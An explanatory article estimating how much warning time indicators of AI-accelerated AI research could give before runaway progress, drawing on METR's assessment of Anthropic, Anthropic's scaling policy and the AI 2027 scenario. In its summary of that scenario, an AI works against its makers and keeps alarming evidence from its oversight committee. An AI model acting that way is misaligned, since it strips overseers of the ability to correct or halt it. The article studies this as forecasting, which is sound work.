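# How much warning time leading indicators could give before runaway AI progress

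## Why AI progress might run away and what a warning window is

In an intelligence explosion, which some people call runaway AI progress, AI systems doing AI research speed up progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. This has not happened, but it is worth planning for because AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, and each successor can do more of it than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop could accelerate far beyond what society can keep up with, and that once it begins "the window for action may close." One can try to estimate how long such a window might stay open and how much of it anyone could use, but most of the inputs are rough.

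### What AI research consists of

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then practise on tasks such as writing code. The learning happens in a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months. Most of the human work happens around that run. Researchers propose a change, such as a better learning algorithm or a new set of practice problems, then write the code to test it on a small scale, run the experiment and interpret the results. They discard most of the ideas they test and use the rest in the next big training run.

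*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) divides the work of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing it, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that found O*NET, the standard catalogue of occupations, far too vague for tracking how much of AI research is now automated.

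AI has moved into these phases unevenly, and furthest into building. By May 2026, Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Code is only part of the job, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a broader, more informative measure, the share of the company's research and development that AI performs. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of that work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August, but running time does not measure how much useful work they did.

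Deciding what to research is the least automated part of the work. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce, and people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic calls the missing skill research taste, a sense of which questions are worth asking, which findings will hold up, and when to give up on an approach. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry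 over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic argues that big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is its reply to the view that the work humans still do is the work that matters most. Its description of recent years seems fair, though Anthropic is talking about its own product. The company also concedes that nobody knows whether present training methods can produce good taste.

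### How a better system joins the workforce

A company that finishes a better model can put it to work on the next one almost at once, in as many copies as its chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power for its models to do about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten (2 million to 200 million). Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI can generate each day. It divides that total by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models used on one test of AI research skills in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's workday.

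The calculation assumes that models match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers. Even so, a hundredth of the estimated workforce would still be far larger than a company's present one.

Hardware and software both contribute to the feedback loop, and researchers combine them in one measure, effective compute, which is training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its computing power and halves the computation needed for a given result has four times the effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that computing power for notable training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows more than tenfold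 a year.

Software progress can speed up more easily than the supply of chips. More chips require factories and data centres that take years to build, while a better algorithm only has to be added to the code. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software-only explosion, in which all the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

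### The idea from Good to Bostrom

The argument that AI progress might run away dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Gizmodo).

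That argument does not establish how fast the explosion would be. Each improvement could be harder to find than the one before, in which case the explosion might take a century. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the passage from human-level AI to far beyond it into three kinds of "takeoff." A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He cared about the difference because it determines what people could do in the time available. They can adapt during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," and the outcome depends entirely on preparations already in place.

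Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system gets smarter as the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). The important moment is "crossover," when the system itself starts to supply most of the effort. After that, each improvement increases the effort going into the next one. Bostrom also expected the difficulty to fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

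*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lays out the argument step by step and finds it unconvincing. The weakest step seems to be the one before crossover, where Bostrom seems to need either growth that is already explosive or a crossover that is close. To show why closeness matters, the guide supposes that Google makes web searches 10% faster. If Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is a feedback loop, but its effect is too small to notice. For the effect to be large, a tool would have to do most of the toolmaker's work. No AI system came near this in 2014, which is why a figure like Anthropic's 26% deserves attention.

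Researchers don't all use Bostrom's labels the same way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, so a ten-month transition is fast on their scale but moderate on Bostrom's. Giving the number of months is safer than using a label.

### The mechanism and what could slow it

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Warnings of this kind used to come mostly from outside the industry.

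The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Older technologies had such loops too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. But as AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that produces the next one. At full automation, when AI systems can do all AI research without people, even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

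Several frictions push the other way.

- **Diminishing returns.** Researchers find the easy ideas first, and later ones take more work. Adding people also helps less and less, because they duplicate each other's efforts or wait on each other's results.
- **Compute.** Testing an idea takes chips. If the experiments that matter must grow along with the largest training runs, a bigger workforce on the same chips will mostly stand in line. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle whether they must.
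- **Data.** The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Biology offers no such shortcut, but AI research largely does: an agent can change some code and see whether the model improves.
- **Hard-to-automate tasks.** If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, research would go ten times faster and no more. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks.
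- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the people or programs waiting for it. Developers can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, and more efficient training shortens the wait, but it is unclear how far either goes.

Chan and colleagues judge that the loop could overcome all of these, on evidence they describe as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They do not think it is self-sustaining yet. Much depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true value could be below 1, the break-even point. The paper therefore gives good reason to think an explosion is possible, but weaker reason to expect any particular date or speed.

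### Fast progress and accelerating progress

AI progress can be fast without being explosive. Chan and colleagues describe the last few years as "rapid but largely steady." Two hypothetical laboratories show why the distinction matters to anyone watching for warning signs. The first doubles the efficiency of its software every 4 months. The second needs 6 months for its first doubling, but each further doubling takes only three-quarters as long as the one before.

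| Doubling | Steady laboratory reaches it in month | Accelerating laboratory reaches it in month |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 8 | 10.5 |
| 3rd | 12 | 13.9 |
| 4th | 16 | 16.4 |
| 5th | 20 | 18.3 |
| 6th | 24 | 19.7 |

At the end of the first year, the steady laboratory is ahead, with three doublings to two, so an observer who compared only those totals would worry about the wrong laboratory. By month 20, the accelerating laboratory has overtaken it and is doubling its efficiency in less than a month and a half. An observer could have detected the acceleration at month 10.5, when the second doubling finished faster than the first, but not earlier, because detecting a change in speed takes two measurements of speed. The example's three-quarters ratio is close to the result of the main calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last,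 assuming full automation and no bottlenecks from compute or data.

### The warning window

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that changes before accelerating AI progress becomes uncontrollable, such as the share of research work that AI does. The warning window is the time between the first detectable sign of self-accelerating research and an end point, for example when progress becomes too fast for people to steer. The length of the window depends on which sign and which end point are chosen.

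Nobody gets to use the whole window. Someone has to take the measurement and make sense of it. The result has to reach people with the power to act, and they may not see much of it: when the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Then those people have to do something, and it has to take effect. What remains is the usable warning time:

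**usable warning time = warning window − measurement delay − reporting delay − response time**

In a hypothetical case, on January 1 AI's share of the research at a company reaches the level that marks the start of self-accelerating research. Progress will pass beyond control on November 1, so the window is ten months. The company measures this share quarterly, so its staff have the figure at the start of April. Lawyers and managers spend two months deciding what to disclose, and the government receives a report at the start of June. Officials then need five months to bring a restriction into force. Everyone does their job, at a pace that would seem fast in most areas of regulation, but the delays use up all ten months (3 + 2 + 5) and leave no time for a wrong reading or an argument about what to do.

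With a window of twenty months, the same delays would have left ten months to spare. Halving the window removed all of that time, because faster AI progress shortens the window but does little to shorten the delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but people would have thought no faster than they did in 1962. Preparation can shorten some of the delays. If the officials in the example had written their restriction in advance and needed one month to apply it, they would have had four months left. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, as Chan and colleagues point out, so such preparation may have to begin years before the window opens.

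## Choosing the first sign and the end point

Two people can expect the same future and still disagree about how much warning there will be, because they measure it between different events. For one well-known forecast from 2025, sensible-looking choices of first sign and end point give warning times from 22 months to less than zero.

### When to start the clock

The earliest candidate for the first sign is a measurable speed-up in research caused by AI itself. It would give the most warning time, but it is also the hardest to detect, because measuring it means comparing a company's pace with the pace it would have had without AI, and no company runs its research both ways. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) expresses the speed-up as the number of weeks of research without any AI newer than 2024 that would equal one week with newer AI. If it would take five weeks, AI is multiplying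 the speed of research by five.

Somebody has to guess that answer, even with good access to a company's data. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says METR's best estimate was that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that anything from 1.3× to 3× would not have surprised METR. A true speed-up of 1.2× would be undetectable at that level of precision.

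A pace of 2× is easier to detect, but people use "2×" for different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier counts only software progress and compares it with a world without AI help. Other measures count all progress, including from extra chips, and compare it with the past. The results can differ a lot. Suppose good ideas are running out, so that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI exactly makes up the loss. The first method gives 2×, while a comparison with the past gives 1×, meaning no acceleration.

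Full automation is the most clearly defined of the three, but it comes late. Research could already be going ten times as fast while people still did a tenth of the work. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

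Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a version of the 2× start. Under the text in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. The first is close to full automation, where its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration," and almost every phrase in its definition affects when the warning period would start.

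The definition begins with "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities." The word "expect" allows the company to act on a forecast instead of waiting for a full year of data. "Aggregate" rules out a leap in one skill, such as coding, while everything else continues as before. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows 9-fold. A year at double the rate would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

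Doubling overall progress is much harder than making researchers twice as productive, and Anthropic warns against confusing the two. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, estimates that researchers would have to work roughly 4 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress, because better algorithms are only one source of progress and finding them takes more than researchers' labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the doubling a much bigger deal than it might sound.

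The new rate must be double "both the rate we'd expect" and "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed," in each case "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D." "Extended" means over at least three model generations. Using two baselines reduces the risk of a false alarm from comparing today with a slow period. If a company would expect to gain 10 points a year on some capability index without AI's help, but once sustained 14, it would have to reach 28 points a year rather than 20 to meet the test. The drawback is that the baseline becomes harder to compare with the present as the period before AI contributed much gets further away.

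The attribution test is whether "it is plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to" automated research or engineering, "as opposed to other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity." A company that doubles its pace by buying chips has to keep buying more to go faster still, whereas automated research can produce better AI that speeds up research further. "Plausible" is a deliberately low standard of proof, which seems right for a warning because a company that waited until it could separate the causes might wait a long time.

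Finally, "continuation of the trend in AI progress" must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration." Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 to clarify that it is not met when AI is speeding up research dramatically but other factors are keeping overall progress constant or slowing it, since those factors might go on cancelling the gains. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the onset of runaway progress, but AI could take over most of the research without ever meeting it, and the other factors could then ease. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." This difficulty now matters in practice, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

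### When to stop it

A pace of 10× is the simplest end point, because whoever is tracking the 2× start can keep using the same measure. At 10×, a normal year of progress takes about five weeks, and a company that measures its pace quarterly gets one reading for every two and a half years' worth of progress. But the choice of 10× is arbitrary, since some organizations might cope at that speed and others might struggle to keep up at 4×.

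Another option is to ignore speed and set the end point at what Lifland and colleagues call top-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Evaluators can test for it field by field, without estimating what progress would have been without AI. Reaching this point doesn't by itself mean that people have lost control, though. If progress were slow enough, they could get there with good safeguards and a working off switch.

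The most important end point is when people could no longer halt development. It is also the hardest to date, and people might recognize it only in hindsight. Its timing depends on what the AI can do, who controls the chips, how much governments and companies rely on the systems, and whether anyone in power is willing to halt development.

### The windows in one scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. Its dates are forecasts from April 2025, when it was published. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario and said that the lead author's median had already moved to 2028. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, the AI Futures Project, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had.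 But in November 2026 the group judged that real acceleration was running five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The main milestones, with speeds from the story and from *Takeoff Forecast*, are these:

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI agents handle routine coding | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Every researcher manages a team of AIs | 3× |
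| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human coders | 4× |
| August 2027 | AI outperforms the best human researchers; the White House grasps what is happening | 25× |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the research | 50× |
| November 2027 | AI can quickly learn to beat top experts in other fields | 250× |
| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which people could keep control | 2,000× |

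These speeds cover algorithms only. The scenario's authors reckon that algorithms have historically supplied about half of all progress and computing power the other half, so they equate March's 4× with roughly 2× overall. (Half of 4 plus the unchanged half comes to 2.5, so one could argue for January instead.) They give no date for an overall pace of 10×, but the same arithmetic requires algorithms to advance at about 19×. If the speed climbs exponentially from 4× in March to 25× in August, it gets there in July. Full automation has no date of its own either, and the nearest milestone is the superhuman AI researcher in August. Counting "early 2026" as February, the windows in months are:

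| First sign | To a pace of 10× (July 2027) | To AI that surpasses top experts (November 2027) | To the last month of control (December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up from AI (February 2026) | 17 | 21 | 22 |
| Pace of 2× (March 2027) | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Full automation (August 2027) | −1 | 3 | 4 |

The warning time depends much more on the choice of first sign than on the end point. Waiting for a 2× speed-up instead of the first speed-up shortens the warning by 13 months, while moving the end point from 10× to the loss of control lengthens it by only 5. The negative number means that anyone who waited for full automation would get the warning a month after the pace had passed 10×.

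The later milestones are close together in time, even though a lot of research separates them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people working without AI would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human, but in their scenario it takes three months. Starting the clock a little late would therefore lose little time, but would leave people with much more research to understand and check.

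In this story, the point of no return comes after the pace reaches 10×. In October, with algorithms advancing at about 50×, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that appears to be working against its makers. In an alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain eventually shuts that AI down. Even in December, people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. But by then the AI's successor is advising senior officials, who would feel its loss as a disability, and it keeps alarming evidence from reaching the committee. People reach the point of no return because nobody wants to stop the AI while they still can.

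The forecast is less precise than its monthly dates suggest. Assuming that AI outperforms the best coders in March 2027 and training compute stays fixed, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task). That is a gap of 13 months, compared with 9 in the scenario. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, which puts the gap anywhere from three months to more than seven decades. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The table is useful for seeing how much the choice of start and end matters, but it is a poor guide to how many months there will really be.

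### Measuring takeoff by its effects on physical technology

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a different end point, based on what AI does to the physical world. Bostrom's takeoff runs from human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), to superintelligence, and Cotra finds both terms imprecise. People who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version in mind, and this earlier starting point makes the wait for superintelligence look longer.

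Cotra measures progress against the average human pace over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress at that earlier pace each calendar year then brought.

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would become vastly superhuman within months of automating its own research, while physical technology barely changed. Centuries' worth of inventions would then follow in months, weeks or days. People who expect a slow takeoff think the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chip production, so it would build over years and people would see physical signs of it before AI could do all of science. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think AI might speed research up modestly or only keep it from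 slowing down. Cotra argues that this disagreement explains much of the dispute over AI policy, because a six-month lead in AI matters far more if it brings a lead of centuries in weapons.

This definition moves the end point later. In *AI 2027*, AI-run industrial zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. With that as the end point, the window that starts at a pace of 2× lasts 21 months instead of 9. The extra year doesn't help people keep control, because they have already lost it. Physical technology would be a good warning sign only if the slow view is correct, and nobody can count on that in advance. It is better for judging how much AI has changed the world than for deciding when to intervene.

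### Choices for a developer and for a government

A developer can see its own pace before anyone else can, so it should measure warning time from the first measurable speed-up, even a doubtful one. Investigating a false alarm takes relatively little effort. A pace of 10× is a sensible end point, because the developer relies on staff who understand what its models are doing. In *AI 2027*, staff start to lose that understanding even earlier. By April 2027 people need several days to double-check what the AI does in one day, and by June most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully. These choices give a developer 17 months of warning in the scenario, compared with 4 months if it waits for a 2× speed-up.

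A government needs a sign it can write into a rule and check against a company's records. A pace of 2× could work, provided the rule defines the baseline and requires developers to report the figure. The natural end point for a government is when it can no longer halt development, since it can order every company in its territory to stop and no single developer can. Nobody can see that moment coming, so a cautious government would aim to have its measures working before AI surpasses top experts. In the scenario, this leaves 8 months of warning.

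Even that assumes officials act when the sign appears. OpenBrain shows its model to the government in February 2027, before the pace reaches 2× overall, and a staffer drafts a memo with options up to full nationalization. The President holds off on major action, and the committee's vote comes eight months later. A government could reduce the risk of delay by tying smaller steps to earlier signs. Anthropic suggests something similar for its own policy, saying it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding measures. For example, officials could be required to draft a restriction at the first credible speed-up, and the restriction could take effect when the pace reaches 2×.

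## Reading how much AI is already speeding up AI research

Estimating the time left requires a starting pace, the current rate of progress as a multiple of the old one. For most of 2026, outsiders had to infer it from released models and from what the companies chose to publish about themselves. METR got a much closer look at Anthropic that autumn, and on November 5 it estimated the company's pace at about 2×. AI seems to account for about 1.7×, though if one serious objection is right, the figure is about 1.4×.

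### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for a little over eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data covered both released and unreleased models, and that METR also reviewed employee surveys. METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

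METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this kind of work, though the companies give it access and tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

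The redactions are the biggest problem for anyone trying to use the result. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it cut most of METR's best evidence. METR quotes Anthropic's stated aim as withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

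Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so the full report might not settle the matter.

### The index behind the estimate

The published case rests mainly on a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark measures progress poorly, because models tend to score near zero on it for a while, climb quickly, and then bunch up near 100%. Epoch AI's researchers get around this by combining many benchmarks. They use the pattern of which models do well on which tests to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability on one scale. A model that already scores near 100% on the easy tests can still gain points on hard ones. Anthropic's version includes some internal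 benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

The pace of progress is the slope, or how many points a company's best models gain in a year. METR found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in the past year. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, based on a reading of METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which implies that the old trend was about 15.

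That confidence interval applies to one way of doing the analysis, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1× to 2.9×. One such choice is when the faster period began. In Anthropic's April 2026 figures for its model Claude Mythos Preview, growth rose to 1.86 times the earlier rate if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, but to 4.28 times if it came with Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. With only a few models after the break, one very good model can change the slope of the whole trend line.

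When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4×. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent speed-up look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the lower estimate misleading. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

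Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models rule out an explanation that the public models alone would allow, in which Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate. He adds that including the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7× to about 1.9×. Anthropic could still have made a jump and also sped up. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well.

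The difference matters for warning time because training a much larger model may give a company a one-time jump, whereas a steeper slope means that every later month brings more progress than before. If dprkay's version is correct, the lasting pace is closer to 1.6× than to 1.9×. But it is one person's fit to a handful of points, and it leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized models.

METR's overall judgment of "around twice" covers only well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined, and METR says the link to wider abilities is uncertain. It also gives reasons the figure could be too high, such as an unusually slow period before October 2025, or too low, such as research being closer to automation than it appears. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching the maximum, which makes recent differences between models harder to measure.

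Still, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. Anthropic came closer to METR's estimate in the document it released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, which put the speed-up at 1.5× or more.

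In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97×. Early in November, in the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97× from 2×, so the outcome of a rule that depends on the difference will in practice depend on who writes the report.

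### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The overall pace of 1.9× may include speedups from sources other than AI, such as hiring good people or buying chips. METR guesses that a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI. It calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that factors other than AI probably had more influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

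To turn the 80% into a pace, take only the part of the speed above the old rate:

- acceleration: 1.9 − 1 = 0.9
- AI's share of it: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- AI-driven pace: 1 + 0.72 = 1.72, or about 1.7×

Splitting the speed-up by multiplication instead of addition gives nearly the same answer (1.9 to the power 0.8 is 1.67). Either result means that if only AI's contribution had changed since the earlier period, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.7 times as fast as it did then.

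The same calculation shows how far the answer moves with the inputs:

| Overall pace | Source of the figure | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 80% | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.08× | 1.05× |
| 1.4× | All developers' models included | 1.32× | 1.20× |
| 1.9× | METR's main estimate | 1.72× | 1.45× |
| 2.9× | Highest alternative analysis | 2.52× | 1.95× |

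The table's rows range from a feedback loop that has hardly begun to one in which AI alone has more than doubled the pace of AI research. The middle rows seem much more likely than either end, but the differences among them still matter when the pace compounds.

Most of this speed-up must come from people working with AI. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life." According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

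### Cotra's estimate of how much faster researchers must be

Cotra estimates that researchers must work 4 to 9 times faster to double overall progress. This range comes from a short derivation that ends at about ten times for today. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, so she reasons from the public result and makes an assumption at each step.

**From overall progress to algorithms.** Cotra equates overall progress with growth in effective compute. Training compute has not been growing unusually fast, so better algorithms have to supply the entire speed-up. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they must now advance three times as fast, because half of 3 plus the unchanged half comes to 2. If they used to provide two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's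 share of it are uncertain. (Starting from an AI-driven pace of 1.7×, the same arithmetic gives 2.05 to 2.4, in the lower half of her range.)

**From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so their labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs, and assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

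**speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5**

Each quantity here is a multiple of what the old trend would have given. If experiment compute has stayed on trend, its multiple is 1, so the labour multiple has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires a labour multiple of 4 to 9.

The answer is sensitive to the exponents. Greenblatt has used a similar model with 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, and this small change lowers the range to 3.5–7.4 times. If labour matters less than compute, the range goes up.

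**From a few months ago to today.** A company that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Growth in staff and chips used to make up for this. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold the pace at 2×. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up from AI may be about 10×. This is the least certain step, and she says the figure could plausibly be much higher or lower.

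Cotra compares 10× to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and do all their thinking, reading, meeting and coding in that time. Giving every researcher nine assistants would not achieve this, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls Cotra's kind of speedup "serial labor acceleration" and judges it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even 4×.

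Together, METR's numbers and Cotra's assumptions imply that Anthropic's researchers have become extraordinarily fast. If that is too hard to believe, something besides AI labour may be behind the speed-up, or the speed-up may be smaller than METR thinks. Direct evidence about how fast the researchers are working would help to decide between these explanations.

### What researchers report and what companies count

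Anthropic's staff report a figure close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to say how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12×. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, because respondents may be thinking of the times the model helped them most. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says that reviewing METR's report took eight hours with AI and would probably have taken a full working week without it, but that few other tasks went that well. Tadepalli also suspects that people who happily answer "12×" would hesitate to say, equivalently, that they had become 1,100% more productive.

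More careful surveys produce lower numbers. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median reported change in speed was 3×, but the median reported change in the value of their work was only 1.4× to 2×, depending on how METR asked. Working faster adds less value if people spend some of the time they save on things that were not worth doing before. METR tentatively suspects that even these answers are too high.

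Self-reports can also be falsely reassuring. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

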